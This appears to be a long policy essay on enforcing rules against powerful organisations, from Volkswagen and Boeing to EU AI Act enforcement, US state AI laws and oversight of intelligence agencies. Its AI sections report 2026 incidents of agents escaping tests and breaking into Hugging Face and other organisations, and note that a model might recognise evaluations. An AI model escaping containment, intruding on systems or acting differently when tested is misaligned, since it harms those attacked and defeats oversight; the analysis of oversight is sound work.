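Regulators tested car emissions in a laboratory, where the driven wheels turned on rollers, nobody steered, and the driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognized these conditions. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the pattern matched a test, the car ran its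 emission controls in full. On the road it reduced them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Running the controls in full on the road would have meant worse fuel economy, more wear on parts or more frequent refills of a cleaning fluid.

Outside researchers, not the EPA, discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how diesel cars performed outside the laboratory. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests at the California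 Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator.

Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations. It recalled cars at the end of 2014 for a software update that it said would solve the problem, but California's engineers retested them and still found high emissions. The two regulators then told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. It had put the cheating software in about 11 million cars worldwide, fewer than 600,000 of them in the United States.

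Most of the money nevertheless went to America. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion there, including about $10 billion to buy back or repair some 475,000 cars and compensate their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies, paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and accepted a monitor for three years. The monitor was Larry Thompson, the former official whose 2003 memo had promoted deferred prosecution. In Germany the company settled with about 260,000 owners in 2020 for up to €830 million. This came to roughly €3,200 per owner, compared with about $21,000 per car in America, though the American figure includes the price of cars that owners handed back. In total, the scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

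Courts also convicted individuals, but slowly, and most of them were below the top level of management. In 2017 American judges sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence in Munich in 2023 after he confessed. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers and sent two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, has always denied responsibility. His trial began in 2024, but the court soon halted it because of his health. He had agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11.2 million, a tiny fraction of what the affair cost its shareholders.

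The penalties were large, but the deception had begun with cars of the 2009 model year. Whoever approved it may have reasonably judged that a regulator that tested cars only in laboratories would never notice.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can't check everything itself, so it authorises Boeing employees to examine Boeing's designs on its behalf. When the House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated in 2020, it found about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role and an FAA office of about 45 people supervising them. The arrangement has a sensible rationale, since the people who know most about a new aircraft work for its manufacturer, but they also depend on the manufacturer for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of these employees reported undue pressure.

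The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. The company was selling the plane as one that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if simulator training proved necessary. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to operate at low speeds. Two of its technical pilots gave misleading information about this change to the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed, so pilots were not told about the system. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, killing 346 people.

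The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the prosecution on the same day. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, which only matched what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

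In January 2024, two days before the term of Boeing's agreement with the Department of Justice ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. That May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent fraud, according to the department's public record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December.

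After Donald Trump returned to office, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. In a non-prosecution agreement signed in May 2025, Boeing agreed to pay a further fine of $243.6 million and $444.5 million for the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on safety and compliance (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors argued that a jury might otherwise acquit the company (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it.

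Some of the families appealed, though Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 others supported the deal. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the families who appealed in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). In 2023 the court had told them that their challenge to the original agreement was premature. It now held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, called this a bait-and-switch in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), published in The Volokh Conspiracy. The judges also held that the victims' rights law gave them no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. In May 2026 the court declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Prosecutors may still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

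The two fines total twice the estimated gain, so they would deter a company weighing expected fines against gains only if it thought the chance of a penalty was more than 50%. Federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain or twice the loss, and the families, counting the loss of life, had asked for more than $24 billion.

But the fines were a small part of what the crashes cost Boeing. Regulators around the world grounded the plane for at least 20 months, and by January 2020 the company put the cost at more than $18 billion. Civil juries are still awarding damages. One awarded a victim's family nearly $50 million, according to Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter’s Death in Boeing Crash*, and another awarded $29 million in August 2026, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Nadia Milleron, whose daughter died in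 the second crash, told Democracy Now! that her family objects to the idea that a company can pay and carry on as before.

### Capture, and other ways to weaken a regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries typically acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that costs every citizen a dollar may be worth millions to a few firms, so the firms follow the issue more closely than citizens do. Stigler tested this on American states' truck weight limits in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucking was less of a threat to the railways' long-distance business. This pattern fits his theory, but it could also have arisen because legislatures listened to farmers in states where farming mattered.

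Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars had become too quick to infer regulatory capture from any policy that an industry liked. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they asked for three things: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and proof that the industry intended and worked for that shift.

By this standard, Boeing's deception of the FAA was not capture, because a regulator that lacks the facts is not favouring anyone. The law on delegation is a better candidate. Aerospace companies lobbied Congress to let manufacturers do more of the certification work, and Congress passed such provisions in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash. The lobbying shows the industry's intent, and the provisions were a change in its favour. It was harder to say at the time whether the change harmed the public, because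 American airliners had an excellent safety record under the existing system of delegation. Congress tightened the rules again in 2020.

The evidence is mixed on whether the "revolving door" leads officials to go easy on companies that might later employ them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But when Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher than their peers. The danger probably depends on what the next employer is looking for, since a lawyer can impress a law firm by winning hard cases, while an examiner can please a company by granting its patents.

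Technical knowledge gives companies power over regulators even without regulatory capture. Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software did, and for a year the regulators could only ask them. Recruiting experts helps, but a regulator that pays government salaries will struggle to match the expertise of the firms it supervises. The West Virginia engineers' work suggests a cheaper approach, which is to measure exhaust emissions without first understanding the code.

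Companies can also use appeals to delay penalties. In 1994, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon appealed until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million. Delay benefits a company even if it eventually loses. If it earns 8 per cent a year on its money, a fine paid ten years late, without interest, costs it only 46 per cent of the nominal sum. An appeal may be justified, however, and courts often add interest, which removes much of this advantage.

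Companies can threaten to relocate more easily than they can actually move. Shipowners have relocated more successfully than most companies, by registering their vessels in countries with lax rules, but ports could still enforce the 1978 tanker standards on ships under any flag. A government that controls a valuable market or harbour can often regulate firms based elsewhere, as the American authorities did with Volkswagen.

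### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should both help and punish firms, starting with persuasion. If a firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves to a warning, then a civil penalty, then prosecution, and finally suspends or withdraws the firm's licence. If the firm reforms, the regulator becomes lenient again. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the broad base, with persuasion.

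The argument builds on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the regulator cooperates when a company cooperates and punishes it when it defects. It also relies on the claim that managers have different motives. Some obey the law because they think they should, and a regulator that treats them as criminals may destroy that goodwill. Others consider only the consequences, and they will respond to persuasion if they believe that harsher measures will follow. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and the right to take action themselves.

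Tests of the theory support escalation more strongly than starting gently. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) studied how the EPA enforces clean-air law, under which repeat violators face closer scrutiny and higher fines. They estimated that if the agency imposed the same total fines without singling out repeat violators, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent. The estimate comes from a model of how plants weigh the cost of new equipment, so it is less certain than a direct comparison.

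Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that after a regulator fined one American pulp or paper mill, violations at mills across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because other mills revised their view of the regulator. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. This fits poorly with a theory in which most cases end with persuasion, although Shimshack and Ward could observe only formal actions, not informal conversations between inspectors and plant managers.

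The way inspectors treat managers also seems to affect compliance. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite studied Australian nursing homes and found that compliance later improved where inspectors had expressed disapproval while treating managers with respect, and worsened where inspectors had stigmatised managers. But Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition regulator and found only limited support for the theory as a whole.

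The threat at the top of the pyramid must also be credible. The FAA could in principle withdraw Boeing's right to build aircraft, but Boeing is one of only two companies that supply most of the world's large airliners, and airlines, workers and the American military all depend on it. Carrying out the threat would hurt the government and the public so badly that it is hard to believe. In September 2025, the FAA proposed a penalty near the bottom of the pyramid, a $3.1 million fine, which is very little for a manufacturer of Boeing's size. The fine was for a series of safety violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

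### When companies gave way

A restriction between those extremes had more effect on Boeing. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA capped the company's production of 737s at 38 a month, and it raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025, after reviewing the production lines. Wells Fargo faced a similar restriction. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016 because its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its existing size until it fixed its controls, and did not lift the restriction until June 2025.

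These restrictions avoid several weaknesses of fines. A fine is a fixed amount, and a company can dispute it for years while carrying on as before. A limit on growth costs the company more the longer the problem lasts, and the company can end it only by satisfying the regulator. Nobody has to estimate the gain from the offence in advance. The limit also harms employees and customers less than closing the firm would, so the regulator can more easily keep it in place.

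The same kind of pressure worked on Volkswagen, which withstood questions for more than a year but confessed when it could not get its next models approved. The tanker owners also risked losing access to ports. In each case, the overseer could withhold something the firm needed soon, and did not have to win a trial first.

The overseer also needed a way to judge compliance without relying on what the firm told it. Port inspectors could look at a ballast tank, and California could run tests that a Volkswagen's software did not recognise. Boeing and Wells Fargo were harder to assess because the fault lay in how thousands of people worked. This may be one reason the restrictions on them lasted so long.

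The threat of prison probably matters too, because individuals can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, but these cases provide little evidence that it does. Volkswagen confessed before any court had convicted its staff, and the only person to stand trial over the 737 MAX was acquitted.

Four cases cannot establish a general rule, especially since these are well known partly because the regulator eventually won. But they suggest that Koonin's point that banks accept supervision because they need a charter also applies to aircraft manufacturers and carmakers. Most software companies, including frontier AI developers, need no such permission, so a regulator must rely more on fines and courts.

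## Enforcing AI law against the companies that build frontier models

Since August 2026 the European Union has had the power to take an AI model off its market, though developers do not need a licence before they release one. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law with special rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

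The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The companies' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers did. In the meantime, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission had promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more questions.

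### The enforcement ladder

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, its "first tool of choice" according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks fail, it can go further:

1. It requests documents and information by a deadline.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or its panel of scientific advisers raises an alarm, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
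3. It requires the provider to comply with a rule or reduce a risk. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these legally binding.
4. It restricts the model's availability in the EU, or has the provider withdraw or recall it.
5. It fines the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can fine a provider just for ignoring an information request. Christoph puts the limit on this fine at 1 per cent of turnover, but Mondaq gives 3 per cent, which matches Article 101 of the Act. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

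The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains that emergency power. It also lets evaluators request the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the company's employees have. They can make the company switch off logs of their activity. A developer that cannot see the evaluators' questions will find it harder to prepare the model for them, the way Volkswagen prepared its cars for emissions tests. The model might still recognise a test on its own, which is one reason to want access to its internal workings.

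Before August 2026, the EU could see a new model only if the developer agreed. That spring, officials were already discussing access with OpenAI but had more difficulty with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

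### What a 3 per cent fine can deter

Suppose a developer has a turnover of €40 billion and expects to gain €5 billion by releasing a model without the required safety work. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, or 3 per cent of turnover. Even if the firm is certain to pay it, it still gains €3.8 billion. The limit would have to be 12.5 per cent of turnover to remove the gain, or 50 per cent if the chance of a penalty were one in four. Turnover is also a poor guide to what a young AI company could gain, because much of its value lies in revenue it has not yet earned.

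Losing the European market could cost the firm far more. Suppose it earns a quarter of its turnover, €10 billion a year, in the EU, and keeps 40 per cent of that after the cost of serving its customers. A ban would then cost it €4 billion a year. Together with the maximum fine, this loss would cancel the gain in a little under a year. The firm could end the ban by fixing the problem, as Wells Fargo eventually did to get the limit on its growth lifted.

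But a ban would take the model away from the European companies and public bodies that use it. An Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7 described the EU as deeply reliant on American software firms, and a ban on a leading American model would probably provoke the US government too. The Commission might therefore hesitate to use the threat, much as the FAA could hardly stop Boeing from building aircraft. A threat to block a developer's next model while leaving the current one on sale would be more credible. Customers would miss an improvement but keep the tool they depended on, while the developer would fall behind its rivals.

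### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on the 26th, although Mondaq dates them to the 29th. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries and had not taken part in informal talks.

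By then the Office also had to deal with break-ins by AI models, which were more urgent. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in October in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

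The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, then told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

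In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission would open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests, the first enforcement step, and was assessing the replies.

Four months is not slow by the standards of such cases. The Commission's enforcement of its rules for large online platforms is probably the best guide to what comes next. Those rules began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but it did not fine the company until December 2025. At that pace, a decision on the 2026 incidents would come around the end of 2028. By then the developers would have replaced the models involved several times, so a fine could punish the old conduct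 but do little about the current risk.

The Office is also small. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, about as many as the FAA had supervising Boeing's in-house examiners. The Commission announced 38 more posts at the end of July. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strict enforcement, recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

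### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, a developer would have no duty to contain its model until containment had already failed, too late for the duty to prevent the escape.

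Bloomberg's sources described a better argument, in which the breach is the failure to assess the risks of internal research. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with risks from developing the models as well as from selling or using them. A company that already sells such a model would then have to plan for an escape before running the test. But anyone who reads the Act this way has to explain what remains of the research exemption, especially for a model that the company has never released. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and a company that asks them to is resisting oversight legitimately.

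### When the overseer relies on the company's own reports

The AI Office learns about most incidents from the companies that caused them. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quoted an official who said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. But by November, Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

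A company may fail to report an incident because it wants to hide it or because it has not noticed it. Suppose a developer notices 60 per cent of its agents' escapes and reports 80 per cent of those it notices. The overseer then hears about 48 per cent of escapes. Even if heavy penalties made the developer report every escape it noticed, the overseer would hear about only 60 per cent. To raise that figure, the developer would have to monitor its agents more closely.

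Reporting rules can weaken a company's incentive to monitor its models carefully. Under the Code of Practice, a provider has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. The overseer therefore has to set standards for monitoring and check that companies meet them. The August requests were a start, but they covered monitoring after release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test.

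The same dependence affects other parts of the Act. In November, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to European leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about how much computing power companies use and the results of their safety tests. Without that ability, the Office has to rely on what companies tell it, much as regulators did when they questioned Volkswagen's engineers.

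### Whistleblowers and outside auditors

Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does. The Commission has set up a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the Act, and it can interview a company's staff during an investigation. Businesses that build products on someone else's model also have a legal right to complain to the AI Office, and they may notice faults that the developer has not admitted. Whistleblowers are most useful when a company is hiding something, because somebody inside has to know about it, but they cannot report an escape that nobody at the company has noticed.

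Outside auditors can search for such cases in the company's records. They have to be independent, and an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to stay on good terms with it. When the Commission appoints its own experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Independent experts may be hard to find, because few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who can have probably worked for one of the developers.

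Expert outsiders also make mistakes. Claude reached the real internet because of a faulty configuration at Irregular, the company that ran the tests with Anthropic. Virkkunen has said that independent evaluators also had loss-of-control incidents. An auditor that runs dangerous tests therefore needs supervision. An auditor that only inspects logs and security arrangements poses much less risk, and could still have asked whether a test environment was cut off from the internet.

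### American state laws

In the United States, Congress has passed no comparable law, so the main rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

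The penalties in California and New York are much smaller than those in Europe. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, $1 million is 0.0025 per cent. No firm expecting billions in profit would change its plans to avoid such a fine. The laws can still affect companies if their disclosures lead to publicity or lawsuits, and if a company publishes a false safety plan, prosecutors have something definite to prove.

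In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from the industry. SB 53, the weaker law that followed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure. In September 2026 Newsom returned to stronger measures, ordering officials to advise him by 16 November on independent verification of safety documents, on-site audits and possible "kill switches", according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). His term ends in January 2027, so any new law will depend on his successor.

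States also have older powers that may give them more leverage. Rohit Chopra, who heads California's consumer services agency, said in November that businesses still need licences for activities such as medicine and banking when they use AI for them. He was considering court action against violators, though he named none. Newsom has required AI companies that contract with the state to meet safety and privacy standards. In both cases the state can withhold something the company wants, but this gives it little control over how a developer trains or tests a model.

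### The fight over federal pre-emption

The federal government has tried to use pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass federal rules that would override state laws.

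Political pressure has worked better than the proposed legislation. Snow (2026) reported in *Nobody is governing AI* that a White House letter effectively killed a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to make their safety plans public. In Florida, an AI bill that the governor wanted also failed, after Washington came out against state action. Both states have Republican governments, which presumably had more reason than California's to listen to a Republican president. Even so, the Utah bill's sponsor planned to reintroduce it, and a group of Republican state legislators asked the White House to let states act.

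The AI industry lobbies on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that favors a single, light national standard for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

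Lobbying seems to have had more effect in Europe, at least on timing. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Snow attributes the delay to sustained lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from Washington, while European officials said they wanted to spare smaller firms the cost. Both explanations may be true. The EU kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which suggests the largest developers did not get everything they wanted.

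In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. A law that only blocks state rules looks unlikely to pass once the new Congress sits in January. But Trump can veto any strong federal safety law until he leaves office in 2029. Most likely, the states will keep their powers and companies will continue to face different rules in different places.

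### What became of voluntary promises

The White House has relied on pledges instead. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord covering internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

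Anthropic's record shows how competition can weaken such promises, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the company committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped the commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company broke no rule, because it had made the promise itself and was free to change it.

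A pledge can have more effect when a law backs it. The Code of Practice is voluntary too, but a developer that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. By contrast, the technology companies that promised at the White House in March 2026 to cover the energy costs of their data centres face no penalty for breaking their word. Indiana and Ohio, however, have passed laws that require large energy users to pay for the infrastructure built to serve them.

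### China's control over public release

China comes closer than either to requiring a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. A provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so strict enforcement would not necessarily make a model less likely to escape from a test. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, which leaves a gap like the one the lawyers see in the European Act.

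### The companies' case against the rules

Developers have reasonable objections to these laws as well as self-interested ones. Different rules in every state raise costs, and small companies have fewer lawyers to handle the work, although SB 53's thresholds already exempt them from its heaviest duties. The White House also argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. These objections support a single national standard, but they do not show that the standard should be weak.

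Security is a more difficult problem. An evaluator who receives a model's weights could leak them or lose them to hackers, and whoever obtained them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The EU requires its experts to follow security protocols, but each additional copy still adds risk. Evaluators could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and computers. The company could then watch them more easily, so the Commission would lose some secrecy.

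Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The leading AI developers are mostly American, so even impartial enforcement would fall mainly on American companies. The accusation would be more convincing if the Commission acted against them for conduct it ignored in a European developer such as Mistral.

Companies could also argue that punishing them for incidents they disclosed would discourage disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before the public knew about the attacks. If the first large fines under the AI Act fall on them, a competitor may decide it is safer to say nothing. But if disclosure brought complete immunity, a developer could take any risk and avoid punishment by reporting the incident afterwards. The Commission could reduce penalties for companies that cooperate, as American prosecutors do, and reserve its heaviest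 fines for companies that concealed an incident or made no serious effort to detect one.

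## Military and intelligence organisations, and the oversight of military AI

Boeing and Volkswagen changed when regulators withheld something the companies needed. Civilian leaders can withhold money and promotions from their armed forces, but doing so for long weakens the country's defences.

*Armed Servants* (Feaver, 2003) analyses civilian control as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about the work and may want different things. In the model, civilians decide how closely to monitor the military. Close monitoring takes time and expertise, and it can slow operations. Officers then decide whether to do what the civilians want or to "shirk", Feaver's term for acting on their own preferences instead. A general who exaggerates the cost of an operation he dislikes, or leaks the plan to a newspaper, is shirking even if he sincerely thinks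 the plan is a mistake. Civilians who find out must then decide whether to punish him.

The general's choice follows the deterrence condition. Suppose he values getting his own way at 10 and would lose 40 if the president dismissed him. He then gains from disobeying unless the chance of dismissal is at least 25 per cent. If civilians notice half of all disobedience and the president dismisses him in one in five of the cases they notice, the chance is 10 per cent. Perfect monitoring would raise it to only 20 per cent, so closer monitoring alone cannot deter him while the president is this reluctant to dismiss generals.

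Feaver thought President Bill Clinton was in this position, because he had avoided service in Vietnam and a public fight with popular generals would have hurt him politically. In 1993 military leaders openly opposed his plan to let gay people serve, and he settled for a compromise. But Congress also opposed the plan, so the generals' resistance may not have been decisive.

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professional officers obey because they accept civilian authority, and that civilians do best to leave them alone in military matters. Feaver replied that American civilians monitored their forces closely throughout the Cold War and that the forces mostly obeyed. He also insisted that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, so an officer may advise against a bad decision but may not prevent it.

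### What secrecy changes

Secrecy makes monitoring and punishment harder. American law lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress, who cannot freely discuss them with colleagues or outside experts.

A legislator who discovers a problem may therefore be unable to do anything about it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so in public, because the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was classified. Three months later the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that exposed the programme, and Congress ended it in 2015.

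Courts tend to accept what the government tells them about national security. After a military aircraft crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without any judge having read it. When the report became public about half a century later, it described a badly maintained aircraft and revealed little about the equipment.

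Judges have some reason to be cautious, since they cannot easily tell which details would help an enemy, and nobody can undo a disclosure. But they do not always defer. In late 2026 federal judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records on the Project Meridian initiative. The Pentagon's lawyers had already promised to keep them, but she considered this a request for trust without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

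### The Church Committee

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. The Watergate scandal had forced President Nixon from office four months earlier, and few senators wanted to be seen defending government secrecy. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an inquiry, led by Senator Frank Church.

The committee interviewed about 800 people over 16 months. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and had secretly opened Americans' mail for two decades. The NSA had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

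Church's committee concluded that the CIA was broadly under control, although he had earlier compared it to a rogue elephant. Presidents had known about some of the abuses or encouraged them. This complicates the principal-agent account, because an American intelligence agency has two principals and can obey the president while deceiving Congress.

The White House could have refused more of the committee's requests, but after Watergate a refusal would have looked like another cover-up. The CIA's director, William Colby, chose to hand over many of the agency's files. The House of Representatives ran a more confrontational inquiry, fought the White House over documents, and finally voted to suppress its own report. Congress also used its power over spending in these years to cut off funds for a covert war in Angola.

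The reforms were substantial. President Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976. Each chamber of Congress created a permanent intelligence committee, and a 1980 law required the agencies to keep both committees informed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a special court that met in secret before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes.

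Officials still sometimes evaded these rules. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration sold weapons to Iran without telling the intelligence committees. After September 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to wiretap without the warrants that the 1978 law required. The New York Times revealed this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress made much of the programme legal.

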